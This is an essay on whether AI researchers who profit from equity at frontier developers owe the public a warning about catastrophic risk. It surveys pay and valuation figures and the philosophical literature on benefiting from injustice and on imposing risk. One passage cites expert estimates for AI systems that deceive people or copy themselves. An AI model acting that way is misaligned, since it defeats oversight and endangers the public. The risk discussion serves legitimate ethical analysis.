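# Does profiting from risky AI development create a duty to warn the public?

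## What do AI researchers stand to gain, and what duty is said to follow?

A person has a profit-based duty to warn if gaining from a dangerous activity morally obliges them to tell the public about the danger. The idea matters for researchers at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Two of these companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights whose value follows the shares. That equity has risen steeply in value as the technology has advanced. Some of the companies' senior researchers also say that the technology could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction.

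A duty to disclose here means a moral duty to tell the public what one knows or believes about a risk. It differs from a legal right to disclose, since a whistleblower law can protect an engineer who speaks without requiring her to speak. Researchers may well have a duty to disclose for reasons unrelated to money, but the question here is whether profiting from the work adds another reason.

### Salaries, options and stock units

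Frontier developers pay high salaries. OpenAI advertised for a "Head of Preparedness", a senior post concerned with AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, or about $322,000 for each of its roughly 5,300 employees, and nearly two-thirds of that was stock, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Anthropic's figures are accounting costs that include benefits and payroll taxes. An employee's actual gain depends on the share price when she sells.

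Most of the equity is options or restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed "exercise price", so an option at $1.30 on a share that sells for $83 is worth $81.70. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, for which the employee pays nothing.

Neither belongs to the employee until it vests, usually after a set time in the job. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options when he joined in 2024; a quarter vested after one year and the rest vest monthly over the next three, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. On that schedule, a person who leaves after two years keeps half of the grant. Most of Anthropic's stock units require four years' service, and none could vest until the company's registration for a stock-market listing took effect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised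 Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

Shares in private companies are hard to sell, so the companies occasionally arrange sales at a set price. In April 2026, Anthropic completed a sale of about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, about $4.66 billion in total, open to selected shareholders, including current and former employees (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*). OpenAI bought back $7 billion of shares from its employees in August (Rahmoune, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*, 2026).

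After a company goes public, its staff can sell their shares only in stages. Anthropic's employees, other than its founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% once the company has published its results for 2026. After that, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic asks many employees to wait 60. Even researchers whose shares have all vested therefore remain financially exposed to the company for some time.

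### Pay and valuations in 2026

In 2025, OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees an average of about $1.5 million each in stock-based pay, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures reported by Fortune (2026). The Journal found that this was more than seven times what Google paid in 2003, the year before it went public. The OpenAI average excludes stock-based pay from earlier years.

Anthropic's outstanding options and stock units covered about 2.8 billion shares on 30 September 2026. At $83 a share, those would be worth $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million per employee, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*. That average includes awards that have not vested. It also ignores the exercise price, but subtracting it would change the average little, since it averages $2.91 per option. Holders of vested options had about $73 billion in paper gains on them, out of $119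 billion on all options, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Divided among 5,300 employees, $73 billion is about $14 million each, or somewhat less if former employees hold some of those options.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how unequal its employees' holdings are. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so most current staff joined after the cheapest options were gone. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees could each hold at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 598 employees, excluding the founders, each hold $100 million or more. Both firms use models built from public information, and Reuters, in a report carried by VCCircle, could not verify either estimate.

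When an employee joined matters a great deal because the share price rose so fast. The table follows an imaginary employee who received 10,000 options in 2024 at that year's average exercise price. The first two prices in the table are exercise prices, which companies usually set at the estimated value of a share.

| Date | Price of one Anthropic share | Paper gain on 10,000 options | Source of the price |
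|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.30 | none | VCCircle |
| June 2025 | $2.38 | $10,800 | Financial Express |
| End of 2025 | $17.66 | $163,600 | Financial Express |
| April 2026 | $25.91 | $246,100 | IBTimes UK |
| November 2026, offer price | $83.00 | $817,000 | NDTV Profit |

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on existing shares and about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts the shares that options and stock units would create (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The share price then fell below $83 at one point, but in early December it was about 45% above that level, at about $120, which implies a valuation of roughly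 $1.6 trillion on existing shares.

OpenAI has not gone public. Investors valued it at $852 billion at the time of the August buyback. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but demand fell short. By 1 December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and that round had not closed. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which drew on the *Financial Times*, also reported that the company had moved its planned listing to the first half of 2027. OpenAI's staff therefore hold equity that is worth a lot on paper but have fewer ways to turn it into cash.

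### Why equity follows the frontier

A share's value depends on what investors expect the company to earn, and customers have tended to spend more with whichever company has the better model. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026. They then stalled, in large part because its next model, GPT-6.2, had a lacklustre debut, according to people interviewed by the *Wall Street Journal* for a report that Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Annualized revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, sees the same pattern at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the registration document the company filed ahead of a stock market listing, he links a slower third quarter to a period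 when its models compared less well with its rivals'.

Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the value of staff equity depends on the development that many safety researchers worry about most.

This overstates the link. The value of equity depends on one company's lead, so a rival's breakthrough can lower it. It also depends on market sentiment. Exame reported that worries about AI spending weighed on Anthropic's offering. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. Shareholders therefore have a financial reason to want safe models, but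 that reason is limited because they can lose at most the value of their shares, while a catastrophe could cause losses to people outside the company far greater than the company's worth.

The argument from profit does not depend on whether the money changes what anyone does. A researcher whose judgement money could not sway still gains when the shares rise, and the claim is that she owes something because of that gain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to take as long as necessary over training and releasing models. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The pledge has yet to face a hard test, but the argument applies even if he was sincere.

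### How large the risk may be

The broadest estimate from 2026 comes from a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk, the experts divided their probability across five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilization-scale intangible damage.

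The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if organizations and governments carried on as they were. The average estimate was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) for "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems able to deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves. It was 16.6% for competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers release unsafe systems to stay ahead. Even with pragmatic safety measures in place, the experts put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

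These numbers are less dire than they look. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The financial threshold of $100 billion is also low for this industry, being less than the $119 billion of paper gains on Anthropic's options. So 21.5% is not the panel's probability of mass death, let alone extinction. An earlier forecasting tournament, which Saeri and colleagues cite, put the probability of extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

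Some insiders give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), responded to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, in September 2026 by writing that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, added in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). These posts show that some senior researchers see a serious danger in the technology they are developing, which is why the question of a duty to warn matters, but two people's posts cannot establish what a workforce of 5,300 believes.

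### The argument in five premises

The case for a profit-based duty to warn runs as follows, with what would defeat each premise set beside it.

1. **Frontier development imposes a serious risk on the public.** Good evidence that the chance of catastrophe is negligible would defeat this.
2. **Imposing the risk wrongs the public, or at least leaves the public owed something.** The premise fails if the public has accepted the risk through a fair process, or if the same people can expect benefits large enough to leave them no complaint.
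3. **Researchers gain from frontier development.** A researcher who would have earned as much in harmless work, or whose equity turns out to be worthless, could deny it.
4. **Those who gain from such an activity owe something to the people whom it exposes.** This extends the beneficiary-pays principle, the claim that benefits which stem from an injustice can create duties to its victims, and it fails if only causing or controlling a wrong can put a person in debt for it.
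5. **What they owe includes disclosure.** If paying compensation or leaving the job would settle the whole debt, or if the public already knows everything the researcher could tell it, the premise is false.

If all five hold, researchers at frontier developers owe the public a warning, and they owe it partly because they profit.

The pay figures make the third premise the easiest to support, at least for anyone who joined Anthropic before 2025. The fifth premise faces the objection that much is already public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the company's registration document contains 93 pages of risk factors and a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies write risk factors to tell investors about threats to their investment, and Mowshowitz thinks this document plays down the danger. Hubinger also gave the public a probability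 and a time frame, which a general warning that AI could be dangerous doesn't include.

Profit is also only one of the grounds on which a researcher might have to speak:

- Inside knowledge creates a duty because the researcher can tell people something that they need and cannot find out for themselves.
- Causing the risk creates one because she is a contributor, someone whose own actions help to bring the danger about.
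- A professional role creates one when the standards of her occupation, like those of engineers or doctors, put public safety ahead of an employer's wishes.

Saeri and colleagues asked their panel who was responsible for addressing each risk. The panel ranked general-purpose AI developers among the most responsible, and AI users and the public as the most vulnerable. They defined responsibility by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. That definition does not mention gain, so the finding supports a duty on developers, but not one based on profit.

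All these grounds apply to most researchers at once, so it is hard to tell what the money contributes. Two less typical cases help separate them. In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had no equity in the company and a salary of $76,000, according to Fortune. He directs the work and knows a great deal about it, but he lacked his employees' financial stake. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrative assistant to manage calendars and expense claims, and promised that equity would be a major part of the pay. Whoever took that job may now be rich without having helped build the models, and perhaps without special knowledge of their dangers. Anyone who thinks that Altman owes the public a warning and the assistant does not must doubt that profit alone can create the duty.

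## When does benefiting from a wrong create a duty to its victims?

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a person can owe something to the victims of a wrong merely because she gained from it. They usually consider an innocent beneficiary, who gains from a wrong without taking part in it or knowingly accepting its proceeds. Apart from her gain, she is in the same position as any stranger. If she has a remedial duty, meaning a duty to the victims in particular to repair or reduce the wrong, only her gain seems able to explain it. According to the beneficiary-pays principle, a gain can sometimes create such a duty.

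The principle matters in practice because wrongdoers die, disappear or run out of money. Duus-Otterström (2017), in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, points out that the principle offers a way to assign responsibility for repair in such cases without simply assigning it to whoever can best afford it. Defenders of the principle have applied it to reparations for colonialism, affirmative action and the costs of climate change.

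### From preferential hiring to the peacock hedge

Many philosophers trace the principle to Judith Jarvis Thomson's "Preferential Hiring" (1973). Thomson defended universities that chose women and Black candidates over equally qualified white men to make amends for discrimination. Her defence drew on the idea that the white men who lost out had gained from this discrimination, even if they had never discriminated against anyone themselves.

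Robert Fullinwider replied with a counterexample in "Preferential Hiring and Compensation" (1975). A homeowner pays a contractor to repave her driveway, but an enemy of hers tricks him into paving the one next door. Fullinwider denied that the neighbour must pay for the new driveway, even though it resulted from a wrong. David Hume had made a similar complaint two centuries earlier, when a contractor repaired his house without his consent and charged him. Hume argued that if courts enforced such bills, tradesmen could go about Edinburgh repairing whatever they liked and charging the owners.

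Daniel Butt defended the principle in "On Benefiting from Injustice" (2007). David Miller, another political philosopher, had listed responsibility for a bad situation, the capacity to fix it, and communal ties as grounds for a special duty to put it right. Butt thought the list was incomplete and used an imaginary island to show why. Knight recounts the example in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck* (2013).

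Butt imagines four people who each farm a quarter of an island and each need 200 kg of a certain plant every year to live. One of them, A, works hard and grows 700 kg. D tries to divert water from B's and C's land to her own, but she miscalculates, and the water from her land and C's flows to B's. B's crop doubles to 400 kg, while C and D grow nothing. D then kills herself, and C will die unless A or B helps. Neither A nor B did anything wrong. If only capacity to help mattered, most of the responsibility would fall on A, who has more to spare. Butt thinks B has a special responsibility to C because B's gain and C's loss came from the same act.

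Butt, in *‘A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable’* (2014), states the principle more exactly: involuntarily benefiting from other people's wrongdoing can give someone an obligation to lessen or rectify its effects. Because the claim is only that this can happen, a defender must first persuade sceptics that it does in at least one case, and then explain which of the countless gains from injustice create an obligation.

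To persuade readers, Butt reworks Fullinwider's example. A woman hires a topiarist to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock and leaves him a note with £1,000. Her enemy swaps the note, so the topiarist cuts the hedge next door, whose owner is on holiday. That owner had meant to order the same peacock from the same topiarist at the same price, but had forgotten to post the letter. He comes home and is delighted with the hedge. When the woman knocks, he opens the door with an envelope of cash in his hand. She explains what happened and asks for the envelope.

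Butt believes it would be wrong to refuse her, but he reports that his audiences disagree about the example. Some readers suspected the unposted letter acted as a kind of contract. He therefore offers a version without the letter, in which the owner sees the peacock, mistakes it for his neighbour's and decides to order one like it if the price is under £2,000.

### Butt's argument from inconsistency

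Audiences disagree about the example, so it cannot settle the matter, and Butt also gives an argument. Someone who condemns a wrong believes that it should not have happened. If she can bring the world closer to how it would have been without the wrong, and would end up no worse off than if it had never happened, then refusing to do so is inconsistent with her condemnation. Butt imagines a man who tells a boy that he is sorry the neighbourhood bully threw the boy's ball over the man's fence, and that the bully should not have done it, but that the boy cannot have the ball back.

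Because of the condition about cost, only the owner of the peacock has to pay. A bystander who paid would be £1,000 poorer than if the enemy had left the note alone. Without the condition, anyone who condemned the trick with the hedge and could afford £1,000 would have to pay.

A sceptic can still ask why that comparison should decide who pays, since a rich bystander might condemn the trick just as sincerely and miss the money much less. Butt answers that a beneficiary who keeps the gain takes advantage of the wrong, and a bystander does not. The owner chooses to keep the envelope, even though he did not choose to receive a peacock. This difference is real, but it will only persuade those who already think that keeping something can be a way of exploiting a wrong.

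Butt limits the duty to the automatic effects of a wrong, not every later consequence. The duty arises when the wrongdoer cannot put things right, and it ends once the victim no longer suffers a disadvantage from the wrong. He thinks the reasons for paying are stronger if the wrongdoer acted to benefit the particular person who gained, as when the owner's mother swaps the notes. He also suggests that people may have weaker reasons to give up gains from losses that were nobody's fault.

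Butt also separates the duty from its legal enforcement. He suspects that some people resist the principle because they hear "obligation" and imagine a court enforcing it, which was Hume's worry. But a person who promises to stand on one leg for an hour may have an obligation to try, even though nobody has the right to force her. Butt therefore offers a modified principle, on which beneficiaries can be blameworthy for keeping what they gained from a wrong, whether or not anyone has the right to make them give it up.

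### Stolen Car, Terrorist Bombing and No Promotion

In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, Barry and Wiens try to distinguish gains that create duties from gains that do not. They start with one case of each kind.

In the Stolen Car case, Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, who knows nothing of the theft. Bill then vanishes and leaves no assets. Susan owes John the car, or something of equal value if she can no longer return it.

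In Terrorist Bombing, a bomb seriously injures several people. Bill and Susan, who are strangers, meet in a café where Bill has retreated to avoid the blast, and they later form an extremely lucrative business partnership. They would not have grown rich without the bombing, but it seems far-fetched that they owe its victims more than other people with the same income do.

The simplest explanation of the difference is restitution, which means returning things to the people who have a claim to them. Susan has John's car, while the business partners have nothing that belongs to the injured. Fullinwider and another critic, Norbert Anwander, held that restitution explains every real case of a beneficiary's duty. If so, the beneficiary-pays principle would be unnecessary.

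Restitution can apply even to someone who never received the stolen property. Suppose that Bill steals John's car, keeps it, and gives Susan his own old one. Susan does not have John's car, but the theft made Bill's gift possible. Barry and Wiens explain this in terms of value. If Bill's net assets were worth *B* before the theft and the car is worth *J*, his assets are worth *B* + *J* afterward, and John has a claim to *J* of that. If Bill gives some of these assets to Susan, and John cannot recover his loss from Bill, John's claim extends to her gift, up to the amount *J*. Lawyers call this tracing.

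No Promotion is the case that restitution cannot explain. In it, the senior members of a law firm create a working environment that systematically disadvantages women who seek promotion. Nobody knows who would have won a particular senior post in a fair contest, so no particular woman can say it was hers, and the man who got it has nothing to return to its owner. Barry and Wiens still find it plausible that the men who benefited have a duty to help put the situation right, beyond everyone's general duty to assist victims of wrongdoing.

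They think this is true even of men who would have won promotion in a fair contest. They compare these men to a company that wins a government contract after a third party pays a bribe on its behalf. The company might have won anyway, but its rivals still have a complaint, and it must at least be willing to bid again under fair rules. Similarly, the promoted men might have to accept a new evaluation.

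### The sustaining-harm criterion

Barry and Wiens propose that an innocent beneficiary has a remedial duty to the victims if and only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains wrongful harm. She can sustain it in two ways:

- She holds an item, or an amount of value, to which a victim has a claim that nobody has yet resolved.
- She holds a benefit that came to her in violation of a victim's claim on a practice or institution, and nobody has yet resolved that claim.

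Stolen Car meets the first condition and No Promotion meets the second. The business partners in Terrorist Bombing meet neither. The injured have unresolved claims, but the partnership's profits do not belong to them, and no unfair practice gave the partners an advantage at the expense of the injured. Barry and Wiens test the criterion on further cases.

| Case | What happens | Does the beneficiary have a remedial duty? |
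|---|---|---|
| Theft and Recovery | Bill sells John's car and gives Susan the money. John later obtains full compensation from Bill. | No. John's claim is resolved, although Susan still has the money. |
| Forced Purchase | Bill steals John's car. John needs another and buys Susan's. | No. Susan profits from the theft but has nothing to which John has a claim. |
| Court Order | The women at the law firm win a lawsuit, and the firm compensates them fully and reforms itself. | No. The men still benefit, but the women's claims are resolved. |
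| Biased admissions | A university discriminates against women. A man applies and fails to get in. | No special duty. He had an unfair advantage but gained nothing from it. |
| Missed Interview | Hank steals Wanda's car, so she misses a job interview and Brent, the only other candidate, gets the job. | Yes. Wanda had a claim to take part in a fair process without obstruction. |

"Theft and Recovery" and "Court Order" are the most informative of these cases, because the gain stays the same but the duty disappears. If gaining from a wrong were enough to create a duty, Susan would still owe John something after Bill had paid him in full.

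Barry and Wiens conclude that benefiting from a wrong can trigger a duty to its victims, but that the duty is grounded in the familiar and fairly strict requirement not to contribute to wrongful harm. Susan did not contribute to the theft of John's car, but by keeping it she contributes to his continuing loss. They add that the recipient need not be better off for the duty to apply, so Susan would have to return the car even if it were useless to her.

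Thomas Pogge, who writes on global poverty, argued that shoppers in rich countries who buy cheap clothes from sweatshops owe something to the workers because they benefit from an injustice, even if they did not contribute to it. Barry and Wiens agree that the shoppers have a duty but explain it differently. They argue that the low prices violate the workers' claims on the labour market, and that shoppers who neither compensate the workers nor press for reform help to keep those claims unmet.

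The resulting duties can be demanding. Suppose a man learns of the firm's bias just as it offers him a promotion. Barry and Wiens think he should refuse, even if this seriously damages his career and he is sure another man will take the post. They are more lenient towards someone who has already spent the money in good faith. In their version of the driveway case, the neighbour believes the new driveway is a gift from a friend and spends the $2,000 he had saved for one on a holiday. He may not owe the full $2,000, but it would be wrong for the victim to bear the whole loss. He could, for example, pay whatever he would have been willing to spend on the holiday if he had also had to pay for the driveway.

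The criterion's weak point is that it depends so heavily on the idea of a claim. In Missed Interview, Wanda has no claim to the job, and the employer treated both candidates fairly, so the criterion seems at first to imply that Brent owes her nothing. Barry and Wiens get the opposite answer by supposing that everyone has a claim that others not obstruct their participation in fair hiring. That may be right, but if a philosopher can add a claim whenever a case seems to call for a duty, the criterion will fit almost any case. Barry and Wiens accept a milder version of this point. They say that people who disagree about whether a beneficiary owes something often disagree about who had a claim to what, and need to settle that first.

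### Is it only luck?

Carl Knight thinks the standard examples support a different theory, luck egalitarianism. Luck egalitarians believe it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through brute luck, meaning the results of risks they did not deliberately take. On Butt's island, B had good brute luck and C had bad. A luck egalitarian will therefore say that B should help C, without giving special importance to the fact that B gained from a wrong.

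To distinguish the two theories, Knight adds Bystander, who is exactly as well off as the beneficiary because of natural talent, and Unfortunate, who is exactly as badly off as the victim because Unfortunate naturally lacks such talent. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, Bystander has no special duty and nobody has a special duty to Unfortunate. Knight finds both results hard to defend, since none of the four chose their situation.

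In Knight's example, the victim and Unfortunate each have $10,000 a year, and the beneficiary gains $10,000 a year from the injustice done to the victim. If the beneficiary hands over the gain, as the principle requires, the victim has $20,000 and Unfortunate still has $10,000. Knight would prefer that they have $15,000 each. He also thinks the principle is a poor basis for duties to the global poor, because it excuses any rich country that can show its wealth did not come from injustice.

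Barry and Wiens reply that luck egalitarianism cannot explain why Susan owes the car to John rather than to anyone who has had bad luck. They add that it gives the wrong result in Terrorist Bombing, where Bill and Susan had excellent brute luck and so would owe a share of the benefit. These replies assume that duties to particular victims exist and that some gains from wrongdoing create no duty, and Knight is prepared to doubt both assumptions.

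The deeper disagreement is about property. Knight argues that we assume John was entitled to his car in the first place when we find it obvious that he should get it back, even if someone else needs a car more. He adds that nobody has shown the present system of property rights to be just. Butt assumes only that people have a legitimate right to at least some of what they hold, in a world where people mostly bear their own losses. He does not claim that the system is just. Anyone who accepts his assumption has a reason to treat theft differently from bad luck, though that reason is weaker the more unjust the background distribution is.

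### Does a shared source matter?

A more precise version of the objection leaves luck aside and compares victims of wrongdoing. Suppose that two wrongdoers, acting independently, each harm one of two equally innocent people, that the harms are equally bad, and that a third person gains from the first wrong. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, she has a special reason to help the first victim. Why should it matter that her gain came from the same wrong as the first victim's loss?

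Robert Huseby rejects the principle altogether in "Should the Beneficiaries Pay?" (2015), and calls the causal link a "quite superficial reason" for favouring one victim over another. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also rejects the principle. According to Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*, he has challenged the common reasoning behind the duties people ascribe to innocent beneficiaries of slavery, colonialism, sexism and greenhouse gas emissions.

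Duus-Otterström offers two answers, using a case in which Ada steals $100 from Bob and gives it to Clare, who is innocent. Someone else has stolen $100 from David, a stranger to all of them. Ada has fled, and Clare is going to give up the money. On Huseby's view, Clare could flip a coin between Bob and David, or give them $50 each.

One answer appeals to what Ada wanted. If she meant both to hurt Bob and to benefit Clare, giving the money to David defeats only half of her plan, while giving it to Bob defeats all of it. This answer works well in such cases, but they are rare, because most wrongdoers do not care who else gains or loses. If Ada wanted only to enrich Clare, and robbed Bob because he was nearby, Clare can defeat the plan by giving the money to anybody.

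The other answer appeals to a looser form of restitution. Ordinary restitution would give Clare a reason to repay Bob even if the wind had blown his money into her garden, so the wrong would play no part in the explanation. Duus-Otterström therefore looks for cases in which the victim never owned what the beneficiary gained. In one, Polly bribes a selection committee to reject Adam, the best candidate. The job goes to Sam, who would otherwise have taken one that paid 20% less. Adam never owned the salary, but the extra income would have gone to him without the bribe. Duus-Otterström proposes "weak restitution", which directs resources to where they would have been if nobody had acted unjustly. This gives Sam a reason to pay Adam rather than another cheated candidate.

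The bribery case comes from Haydar and Øverland (2014). In *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice*, they argue that a strong requirement to give up a benefit arises only when further factors are present. One such factor is interference with an organized competition, like the contest for the job. Their contrasting case is an unjust invasion that destroys one country's oil facilities, which raises the world price and enriches another oil producer. They think this producer owes the invaded country nothing special, since the two compete only loosely, by selling in the same market. Duus-Otterström disagrees, because the extra revenue would have gone to the invaded country without the invasion.

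His position needs a limit, or it would also cover oil workers in the invaded country who lost their jobs and happened to find better ones. He borrows one from Robert Goodin and Christian Barry, who require the gain to be an essential, not incidental, feature of the injustice. The limit fits Terrorist Bombing well, since the partners' profits did not come from the victims' injuries. It is harder to apply in markets, where one firm's losses spread to its suppliers, customers and rivals.

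Duus-Otterström's answers don't fully support the beneficiary-pays principle. He mostly assumes the beneficiary will give up the gain and asks who should receive it, which leaves open whether she must give it up at all. Weak restitution does offer some reason to choose Sam, who has the extra income, over people in general. Duus-Otterström thinks these reasons are only "somewhat important" for innocent beneficiaries and are easily outweighed when someone's basic needs are at stake. This greatly weakens Knight's worry about Unfortunate, but it also makes the principle fairly modest.

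### What kind of justice, and which gain?

Butt and Duus-Otterström both treat the principle as part of corrective justice, which concerns the repair of particular wrongs. Giulio Fornaroli has argued that it belongs instead to distributive justice, which concerns how a society shares out its goods overall. The classification affects who should receive the money. If Clare must give up her $100 because someone wronged Bob, she has an obvious reason to give it to him. But if she must give it up because it distorts the overall distribution, she has no obvious reason to prefer Bob to David or to someone poorer than both.

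Corrective and distributive justice may apply in different circumstances. Butt says that a state which redistributed all the effects of luck would not need his principle, because it would already redistribute the gains from wrongdoing along with every other undeserved advantage. He is asking what individuals should do without such a state. The corrective reading is more natural for them, since an individual can repay a neighbour but cannot change how a whole society distributes advantages.

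How to measure the gain is also unsettled. Brian Berkey has asked whether the relevant gain is from a single unjust act or from injustice all things considered. Suppose a man at the law firm in No Promotion earns £10,000 a year more because of its bias against women, but racial discrimination elsewhere has cost him £15,000 a year. If only the firm's bias counts, he has gained and the women have a complaint. But injustice as a whole leaves him £5,000 a year worse off, so on that measure he has no net gain to repay.

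The sustaining-harm criterion favours looking at the single act, because the women's claims remain unresolved whatever other people have done to him. Barry and Wiens take a similar view of victims. If the theft of John's car led by chance to a meeting that changed his life for the better, Susan would still owe him the car. But the man's overall position seems relevant to how much he should have to give up, and it would be harsh to ignore it entirely.

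Whether someone gains from a wrong also depends on the comparison used. On the usual counterfactual view, a person benefits from a wrong only if she is better off than she would otherwise have been. A man who was promoted in a biased contest, but would also have won a fair one, has then gained nothing from the bias. On the actual-sequence view, he has benefited if the wrong produced a good that he received. Barry and Wiens's judgement about the bribed contract fits the actual-sequence view better.

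Sometimes it is unclear which injustice is the relevant one. With climate change, Duus-Otterström notes, the gains might come from excessive emissions, from governments' failure to prevent the damage, or from the changing climate itself, and the beneficiaries differ in each case. In *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits* (2024), he later defended the importance of old emissions against Axel Gosseries's claim that emissions before 1990 do not matter morally for present duties. *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* acknowledges that the question of what it means for a benefit to flow from an injustice affects any theory of what beneficiaries owe.

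### The three conditions

The principle's defenders disagree about its ground and its strength, but a duty of the kind they describe requires at least the following:

1. **A wrong.** Someone has acted unjustly, or maintains an unjust practice. Butt's extension to blameless losses needs a separate argument and gives weaker reasons.
2. **A gain that stems from the wrong.** The connection must be closer than the one in Terrorist Bombing, where the wrong merely came earlier in the chain of events.
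3. **Victims to whom the beneficiary owes something.** They must have a complaint that nobody has yet resolved, and it must give the beneficiary a reason to help them in particular.

Researchers at frontier developers fit these conditions imperfectly. The wrong, if there is one, lies largely in exposing the public to a catastrophe that has not happened, so it is unclear whether the public yet has a complaint that anyone could remedy. The researchers' equity gains are tied to the development that creates the risk, so they resemble the promoted men more than the business partners, although some could have earned as much elsewhere. Most also help build the models, so they are not innocent beneficiaries, and they have nothing like John's car to return. The administrative assistant Anthropic sought to hire in 2024 is closer to the philosophers' examples. On Barry and Wiens's account, even she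 would owe the public something because of her shares only if keeping them helped sustain a wrong against it.

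## Can profit from a risk create a duty before anyone is harmed?

In the standard examples of the beneficiary-pays principle, somebody has already lost something, such as a car or a fair chance of promotion. Nobody has yet lost anything to an AI catastrophe, which may never happen. The public faces a pure risk, one that has not turned into harm. Anyone who argues that profit creates a duty therefore needs a reason to think that imposing such a risk wrongs people, or at least gives them a claim to something.

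### Does a risk wrong anyone if nothing happens?

Suppose a man hangs a safe over a pavement. A woman walks under it every morning for a year without noticing it, and it never falls. In *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd uses a suspended safe to argue that an unnoticed risk that comes to nothing does no harm. The woman's life has gone no worse than it would have without the safe. Hurd also thinks the man has not wronged her, on the maxim "No harm, no foul".

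She distinguishes culpability, which concerns the person, from wrongdoing, a word she would reserve for inflicting unjustified harm. In her view, a reckless driver who hits nobody is still culpable, so the state may punish him, but he owes no compensation to the pedestrians he missed.

Claire Finkelstein defended the opposite view in "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003), arguing that exposure to a risk is itself a harm, separate from any injury that follows. On her view, a factory that exposes its workers to a carcinogen harms all of them at the time of exposure, including those who never fall ill. Most people would pay something to avoid such exposure, which gives this view some support. The woman under the safe is a harder case, because it is hard to say what she lost.

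John Oberdiek offers an answer in "The Moral Significance of Risking" (2012), where he argues that risks reduce people's autonomy by taking away safe options. If someone sets traps in a field, a walker who happens to miss them all has still lost the option of crossing safely. The woman likewise lost a safe route, whether or not she knew it. Hurd could reply that this loss is very slight, since the woman reached the other end of the street unhurt every day. The loss seems greater when the risk is a global catastrophe, because people then have no safe alternative.

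*The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) compares two equally reckless drivers, only one of whom kills a pedestrian. According to the paper, the other driver acted just as unethically, because he too risked being responsible for a death. The paper also argues that if one in every 1,000 acts of some kind ends in tragedy, nobody may justify performing thousands of them by saying that each is probably safe. Someone who performs 1,000 such acts has about a 63% chance of causing at least one tragedy. The same objection applies to a company that releases one model after another and defends each release as probably safe.

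Any view that risks can wrong people needs a limit on which risks count. *Absolutist AI* (2023), a paper about giving AI systems strict moral constraints, points out that a ban on every act with any risk of killing would forbid taking small risks that seem permissible, such as driving to the shops.

Hurd mainly discusses what people owe once a risk has passed, whereas the risk from AI is still present. While the safe hangs over the pavement, its owner clearly ought to take it down or close the path. Hurd can agree, since the owner would be culpable if he left it there. She would deny only that he has wronged the people below before it falls. Applied to AI, her view implies that the public has suffered no wrong that anyone could remedy until a catastrophe happens.

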